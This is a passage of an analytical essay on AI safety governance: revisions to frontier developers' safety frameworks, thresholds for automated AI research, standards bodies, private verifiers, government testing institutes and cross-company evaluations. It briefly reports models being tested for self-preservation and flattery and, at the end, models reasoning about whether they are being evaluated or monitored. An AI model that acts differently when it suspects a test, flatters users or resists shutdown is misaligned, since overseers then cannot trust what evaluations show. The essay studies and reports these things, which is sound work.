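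The clause could be read more favorably as a deterrent. In the repeated game of the first section, cooperation survives because a party that races alone loses the other's cooperation. Similarly, a developer tempted to release without safeguards might hold back if it knew that OpenAI would loosen its own in response, erasing the developer's advantage. But OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a changed level of risk, not as a threat, and the public would suffer much of the harm from any retaliation.

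Google DeepMind's framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", with early warning tests meant to go off before a model reaches them. In the 2024 version, the company wrote that if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take additional steps to make sure the model didn't reach the level unprotected. The second option already allowed it to avoid a pause. In February 2025 it went further, describing its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. By April 2025, all three companies' frameworks took competitors' behavior into account, ten months before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

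### The argument about revision

Critics of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite argue that a company isn't bound by a promise it can rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong essay defending the change, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had irrevocably committed itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them so more than a dozen times, and had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

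If these accounts are accurate, the harm goes beyond one company's reputation. Employees may have joined, and rivals and legislators may have held back, because they thought the promise was firm. The next company to make such a promise will find it harder to convince anyone.

Defenders reply that the early thresholds were guesses, and the record partly supports them. In 2023 Anthropic planned stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't require those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also found that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months. The company had missed the old deadline by three days, which it says allowed more thorough testing, and holding it rigidly to the 2023 text would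 have produced worse tests.

The defense of dropping the pause concerns what rivals would do, not what Anthropic has learned about testing. Suppose the first developer to build a very powerful system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. If a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. If the careful one pauses and the other doesn't, the risk rises to 20 percent. If the pause persuades the other to stop and become careful too, the risk falls to 5 percent. With these invented numbers, pausing reduces the risk only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to follow.

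So the disagreement is largely about how rivals respond, and there is little evidence on this. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation that it writes "has not yet arisen," in which it would have to stop while careless developers continued. The calculation also assumes that a rival is equally careless whether or not anyone is competing closely with it, but in some of the models in the first section, close competition leads developers to take fewer precautions. If this is right, a developer that stays in the race makes its rivals more careless, an effect the defense leaves out.

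A framework could allow the revisions that defenders want without letting a company cancel a promise when it becomes inconvenient. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It could instead let improvements to the tests take effect at once, but give six months' notice before weakening what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Rivals and officials would then have time to react before the protection was weakened.

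Some revisions have tightened the policy. Since 2026 Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months and share the full version with at least 200 employees. The trust can demand an external review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers. These rules make a breach easier to detect but do less to penalize one, because Anthropic still decides how to respond to a bad report, except where laws now require companies to comply with their own frameworks.

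### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to judge. It matters because AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other danger sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in their best extended period before AI helped much. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

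Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A developer going twice as fast would need two years' gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is normally three years of progress. Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then accounts for the computing power researchers need for experiments, and concludes that AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times to keep it there.

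Companies don't agree on where to set such a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI researcher or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research, and its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. A developer could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's Critical level.

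Anthropic also changed its own definition of the threshold on July 8, 2026, a week before the cutoff date for its next risk report. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI doubled the pace of progress only by offsetting a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, the overall trend would not be accelerating. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had been difficult to define. The reasoning is defensible, but the company settled a disputed point about the threshold just before measuring itself against it.

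In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. The company was less confident in the unredacted report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

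METR, the nonprofit that also tracks companies' frameworks, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report along with other unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what they called the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

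If the 1.97 figure was right, Anthropic's public statement that the speedup was less than two was literally true. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 0.03, and readers told only that the factor was less than two could not have known how close it was. METR had raised a similar concern about the previous report, from February 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

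On November 10, five days after METR published its review and a separate assessment of research speed at Anthropic, the company amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

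Anthropic defined the threshold, chose the baseline, measured its own progress, decided whether the result counted, and controlled how much of the evidence outsiders could see. When a result is this close to the threshold, reasonable choices at each of those stages can determine the answer. METR could tell readers that the answer was in doubt, but it couldn't show them most of the reasons or overrule the company. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It gave METR the evidence that made the disagreement possible, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with publishing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

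The consequences of crossing the threshold had also changed. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, and Anthropic would have had to hold the model back without it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends comparable security for the industry but doesn't promise to meet that standard itself. It does promise ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. It will delay development only in the two situations described above.

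Milder consequences make it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold. A developer that must stop when it reports a positive result has a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive, particularly if it assesses its own results. The milder consequences may have made the November announcement easier, but they also mean that Anthropic could report one of the most serious findings in its policy and continue developing its models.

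## Industry and formal standards bodies

Anthropic had to judge for itself whether it had crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because no outside body had written a standard for deciding this. Developers also lack an outside standard for assessing biological weapons risk. In the weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4, access to the model raised the average score from 25 to 63 percent. A rival might test biologists instead of amateurs and give them an afternoon instead of two days, which would make its result impossible to compare with Anthropic's.

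A shared standard would fix those choices in advance, including how large a difference counts as dangerous, which can by itself decide whether a model passes. Anthropic's model raised the average score by 38 points, multiplying it by about two and a half. It would fail a standard that capped the increase at 30 points but pass one that allowed the score to triple.

Developers could write such a standard together in an industry association or leave it to a formal standards committee. A government could also license private verifiers to write it. These groups differ in how much they know about AI, how long they take to write a standard, and what they can do about a developer that doesn't meet it.

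### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House pledge. It is a nonprofit for companies that build or deploy frontier models at scale. According to its *Membership* page, applicants must prove that they have the necessary expertise and resources, and must publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry risks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the rules, members also commit money and staff time for at least three years and need a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release.

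These admission conditions require a company to have a review process, but not to show that the process has ever stopped anything. The Forum is not known to have disciplined or expelled a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers threats, worrying new capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Lawyers were involved partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other.

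In a later *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum is describing its own success, and outsiders can't see most of what the companies share.

It makes sense that an industry club would do well at sharing information about vulnerabilities. If one company finds a prompt that extracts weapons advice from several models, it loses little by warning the others, and an attack involving any company's model would hurt the whole industry. That makes sharing an assurance problem, in which each company is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to, so the agreement can survive without penalties. A standard that kept a profitable model off the market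 would create something closer to a prisoner's dilemma and be much harder to maintain.

Expulsion would also be an awkward punishment, because the expelled company would stop hearing about new jailbreaks. Its models would become easier to misuse, and much of the harm would fall on the public. Expulsion from the Forum could embarrass a company, but the remaining members would have to agree to set a precedent that might later apply to them.

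The Forum's guidance can still matter outside its membership. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they approach using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Voluntary advice among competitors can therefore become something a company has to address publicly.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

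The best-known formal standard for AI comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organizations made up of national bodies, and their joint AI subcommittee gives each participating country an equal vote. As of August 2024, the subcommittee had 39 participating countries and had published 31 standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

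ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI inside an organization. The organization decides which of its activities the certificate will cover, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls and records its reasons. It also has to audit itself and fix the problems it finds. For certification, the organization hires an outside company, since ISO doesn't do inspections itself. The company's auditors read the documents first, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. An organization that neglects its own procedures can lose the certificate and any customers who require it.

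The certificate covers this management process, not the safety of a particular model. Suppose a developer lists biological weapons among its risks, assigns a team to test every model, and keeps good records of the results. It could earn a certificate even if its test were too easy to reveal a dangerous model. The auditors would check whether the team ran its planned test and reported the results to the right manager, but they wouldn't run their own test.

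A good audit of controls is still useful because it might catch lapses like Anthropic's failure to apply its classifiers to contractors' conversations for almost a year. But buyers who take the certificate as proof that a model is safe misunderstand what the auditors examined.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it had found the standard unsuitable. The standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organization's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's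 health, safety and rights, so a company could manage the first kind of risk very well and neglect the second.

### JTC 21 and the AI Act

Europe therefore needed its own standards. Since 1985 the EU has often written only the essential requirements for a product into law and left the technical details to standards organizations. The Commission asks for a standard, the organizations write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. A company may comply another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirement.

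Two of these organizations, CEN and CENELEC, created a committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that they missed this deadline and then an extended one of August 2025.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived on schedule. The Commission announced on October 19, 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). That was 18 months after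 the original deadline for the whole set, and the committee was still working on the rest.

In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organizations and a timetable that was tight from the start. The Act also contained requirements that no existing international work covered, and the committee had to build consensus among an unusually large and varied group.

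In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Smith's reasons are enough to explain why the standards were late, but the arrangement still creates a bad incentive, because a company that wants a rule to apply later can benefit if the committee it sits on works slowly.

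None of this work would give a developer a test for biological weapons risk. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, and by October 2026 it had not requested standards for those models. It refers their developers to a Code of Practice, which helps them comply but doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### Private verifiers and SB 813

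*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes a different system. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking AI, while the government would monitor their results and revoke the licenses of those that did badly.

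California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, relied on a reward instead of the compulsion Hadfield and Clark had proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original design, in which the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have civil immunity for harm the model caused. Participation was voluntary, but McNerney's office said developers that failed to meet the standards could lose their certification.

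The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, planned to try again with a different form of legal protection. McNerney amended the bill in January 2026, the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 in August, and the governor signed it on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

By then the law was much more modest. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest and false statements.

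The final text drops the immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself, and no developer has to hire a verifier. An earlier version listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks that verifiers' plans had to cover, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026), but the final text has no such list.

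Dropping the immunity removed a serious flaw. A developer with immunity would have had less to fear from a disaster, and if the verifier had made a mistake, the victims would have borne the loss. But it also removed the main reason to participate. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request an audit.

Other governments took up the idea in 2026, mostly in small steps. Virginia passed a law in April ordering a study of it (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot program for up to five verifiers, and companies that pass verification will be able to use the result as supporting evidence in private lawsuits.

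A proposal in Congress is closer to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US safety institute, would license verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could then go to court. This would tie detection to a real penalty, but it was only a draft, and Fathom advocates the approach.

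The table shows what would happen to a biological-weapons test under each arrangement. The times for the Forum and JTC 21 are rough guesses based on their earlier work.

| | Who would write the test | How long it might take | Who would check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members' own experts | About a year, like the information-sharing agreement | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Each developer, for its own use | As long as the developer likes | The developer, while auditors check its procedures |
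| JTC 21 | Committee experts, if the Commission asks | About three and a half years, like the first AI Act standard | The developer, with EU regulators able to investigate |
| SB 813 | A private verifier | State criteria due by January 2028 | The verifier, if the developer hires one |

### Too slow for AI?

If the Commission asked for a biological-weapons standard in January 2027 and JTC 21 took as long as it did on the quality management standard, the new standard would arrive in June 2030. Updating it could take years more. ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner. Anthropic, by comparison, went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months.

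Speed isn't always an advantage, since Anthropic could move so fast partly because it needed nobody else's agreement. Some parts of a standard would also last much longer than others. A rule that nobody on the team that built the model may grade the weapons plans could be good for decades, while the test questions might be useless in a year because newer models will have seen them in training. A formal committee could write the lasting rules and leave the questions to a body that can change them quickly. SB 813 goes some way toward this by having verifiers propose their own methods and requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly.

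The drawback is that the body in charge of the questions would hold much of the power. If it made them too easy, a dangerous model could pass even though the formal standard had not changed.

### Who is in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 survey, more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for several of the main standards, and Europe's trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The Commission also argued that companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards.

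The survey is hard to check. JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whose largest client is a frontier developer. Counting participants also doesn't measure the advantage of being able to pay someone to attend meetings for several years. The EU gives the main consumer group an average of €1.37 million a year for work on all standards, not just those for AI, and the Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

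The Commission has some protection against a committee that writes weak rules. Its officials attend meetings as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, which would then have no legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it. But refusing a standard that is already late would leave companies without one unless the Commission wrote its own specifications, and in February 2026 it said it was not planning to.

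Outsiders could more easily judge the complaint if they knew who the experts worked for. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Private verifiers face a more direct temptation, because the companies they judge also pay them. SB 813 lets a verifier charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. A disappointed developer can still hire a more lenient verifier the following year. Suppose a verifier would lose a client worth $1 million if it failed the client's model, and its license is worth $10 million in future business. The verifier then profits from passing a dangerous model unless the chance of losing its license for doing so is above 10 percent. Competition among verifiers can improve safety only if the government checks their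 work often enough to keep that chance high.

### Standards for tests that don't work well yet

A committee can also write a standard too early. Under the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards, tests must be reproducible and wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Both requirements are hard to meet for tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, because the results depend on the participants and the graders, and nobody can ethically check whether a high-scoring plan would produce a working weapon.

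Small trials make this worse. Suppose a trial found the same 38-point gap as Anthropic's, with ten people in each group and individual scores that typically varied by about 20 points around their group's average. The standard error of the gap would be 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 56 points. The trial couldn't show whether the model had exceeded a limit of 30 points. With 100 people in each group, the range would shrink to about 32 to 44 points, which is entirely above the limit. But a developer would have to recruit 200 people, perhaps for every major model.

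Even so, a committee could standardize how developers run and report these trials before it agrees on a limit. It could specify a minimum number of participants, how much training they may have, and how to choose the graders. Developers' results would then be comparable, making it easier to set a sensible limit later. Setting the limit first would be riskier, since developers might spend years designing models to pass a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

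### Letting safety institutes supply the content

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government AI safety institutes should provide much of this technical content. The national bodies in ISO and IEC mostly lack deep expertise in AI and depend on experts from their own countries, which gives industry a chance to influence the standards. The institutes have their own technical staff, and some already test models. The paper suggests that if they became the national bodies' main advisers, they could represent the public interest and help prevent industry from capturing the process.

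They could also work outside the traditional committees. The paper proposes that a small group of like-minded governments agree on safety thresholds for frontier models, because such a group could move quickly and revise its work often. For the US and China, it suggests less sensitive subjects, such as incident response plans, where a common standard might build some trust. ISO and IEC would be better suited to shared terminology, which benefits from involving as many countries as possible.

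Biological-weapons tests are another reason to involve the institutes. Publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon, and would let developers train their models to do well on the tests. A committee could publish the method while an institute kept the questions secret and updated them as models improved.

Most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to do this, as the paper acknowledges, and getting either depends on political support. Chinese and American developers would also find it harder to accept an international standard with secret questions, since they have little reason to trust each other's governments.

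## Shared testing by government institutes and rival companies

Government institutes and rival companies have already run shared tests of frontier models, including companies' tests of each other's models, without waiting for a formal standard. In a shared evaluation, either one tester runs the same tests on several companies' models, or several testers examine the same model. Using the same tests on every model lets a tester track progress over time and compare companies, which the companies' own separate tests rarely allow. The UK institute (AISI) has built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* could therefore compare the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with earlier frontier models, and reported that it was a step up.

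A government institute also has no model to sell, so it loses nothing directly if a bad result stops a developer's profitable release. It still has interests of its own, including keeping the access that companies give it.

### How the UK and US institutes get access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organization inside a government department. It reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Companies give it models voluntarily, often before release, and it has no power to block a release. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers."

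The Biden administration founded the US institute as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee (2026). AISI's October post mentions a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body under a third name.

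CAISI also depends on agreements with companies. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026), a spokesperson describes them as updated "MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which normally aren't enforceable in court.

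In May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals wouldn't hide what a model could do. CIO Dive reported that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, later took the announcement down.

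A month later, President Trump signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency (NSA) will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval.

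The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the details of a voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret five weeks later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration has since declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

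*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and points out that nobody outside it knows whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI did get a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so any such ban can't have been absolute.

In terms of the game from the first section, the institutes raise the chance of detection but impose no penalty themselves. A developer that gets a bad result can release the model anyway, though it may worry that the institute will publish the result or that officials will remember it when they award contracts or write laws. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of the US framework to face informal pressure and reputational risk if most others join.

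Voluntary access also limits what an institute can tell the public. In December 2026 AISI published results for a recent model under the code name DERWENT, without naming the company that built it. An anonymous score doesn't show a rival whether a particular competitor is being careful. Rivals learn even less under the US framework, because they don't know what the tests are.

### What the UK and US found in 2024

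The UK and US agreed in April 2024 to test models together, according to a timeline by EA Crux Project. That November their government institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by one of OpenAI's o1. Both institutes had access to the models before release. They ran separate tests on Claude, covering biology, hacking, software development and how well the model's safeguards held up.

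Their hacking tests seemed to differ on how Claude compared with other models. In the US tests, Claude solved 32.5 percent of 40 public challenges, slightly below the best comparison model's 35 percent. In the UK tests, it solved 36 percent of the challenges at what the institute called apprentice level, compared with 29 percent for the best comparison model.

The disagreement between the institutes is smaller than it looks, because Claude was behind by only one challenge out of 40 in the US results, with 13 (32.5 percent) to 14 (35 percent). The institutes also used different sets of challenges, and scores on this kind of test depend on how many attempts a model gets and which software tools it can use. Together, the results suggest that Claude is roughly as good at hacking as its strongest competitors, which is a more reliable conclusion than either ranking.

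Reusing a test was more informative than comparing results from two different ones. A month later, the US institute gave o1 the same 40 challenges it had given Claude, and o1 solved 18 (45 percent), five more than Claude had. Neither company could easily have made that comparison alone, because neither had early access to the other's model.

The institutes published their Claude report about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic could use the findings earlier, but customers and legislators couldn't have used the report to argue for a delay. An institute without legal powers could still have more influence if it published a short summary on the day of release, provided the developer had agreed to this before testing began.

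### The international network

Governments announced an international network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the UK and US institutes had already done.

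In its first three joint exercises, the members mostly tested their own methods to see whether institutes in different countries could run the same evaluation and get the same result.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it stuck to the facts in a text | Small differences in setup can change the scores |
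| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, on harms such as privacy violations and crime | Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check automated grading |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Testers need to read what an agent did at each step, as well as whether it succeeded |

Test setup matters when a rule depends on a score. Two institutes in different countries might test the same model against a limit of 50 percent. If one lets the model write long answers and gets 53 percent, while the other cuts the answers short and gets 47 percent, the model would be over the limit in one country and under it in the other, even though both institutes ran the test correctly. A common standard would have to specify the length of the answers as well as the questions.

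Testing in several languages creates a different problem, because the model itself may behave differently in each one. If a model refuses a request for help with fraud in English but not in Swahili, an institute testing in English and a Kenyan one testing in Swahili should get different results. Averaging them would hide the weakness. It is more useful to find out whether the model, the translation or the grader caused the difference, which requires people who speak the language.

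The models in the first two exercises had openly available weights, so each institute could run its own copy without a developer's permission. This made the exercises practical, but institutes learned little from them about the unreleased models that worry governments most. Institutes still get access to those through separate agreements with companies. Institutes also work in pairs. In 2026 AISI announced closer cooperation with Australia's institute on evaluation methods, and a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI.

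### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. They did so even though Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

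OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through a public interface. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the safe behavior they had learned in training, which was largely what the companies wanted to examine.

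In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to trick the model into revealing a secret password. Both Claude models got perfect scores, as did o3. The Claude models were also best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader.

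Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, held up well in these tests. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1, a general chat model, was more open to misuse.

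The test for invented facts shows why the results don't produce a simple ranking. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, and their accuracy on the rest was still low. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. A hypothetical model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong gives fewer wrong answers than one that answers 90 and gets 36 wrong. But half of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 40 percent of the second's. Each company could therefore choose the measure that favored its own product.

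OpenAI warned against exact comparisons for another reason. It had developed some of its tests by having people search for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models and then replaying those conversations to other models. Claude might resist those conversations and still fail against attacks designed for it. A company's tests can therefore make a rival's model look safer than it is, even if everyone is trying to be fair.

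A competitor has skilled staff and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. It also has a reason to be gentle in public if the company it is testing is about to publish a report on the competitor's own models. This could lead to useful private criticism but overly polite reports. I think the exchange was valuable mainly for the problems it might uncover, and much less as an independent verdict on either company.

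The exchange also came too late to affect a release, because both companies tested models that customers were already using. OpenAI called it a pilot, and nothing obliged either company to take part again. OpenAI wrote that more standardized tools would make future rounds easier and suggested that bodies such as AISI and CAISI could help with this. A stronger version would commit both companies to testing each other's next major model before release, perhaps with an institute holding the results until both were ready. Each company would then have to trust a competitor with its unreleased product or let the institute run the competitor's tests.

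### When the model suspects a test

All of these arrangements assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use, which is getting harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK institute AISI on December 2, 2026, warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

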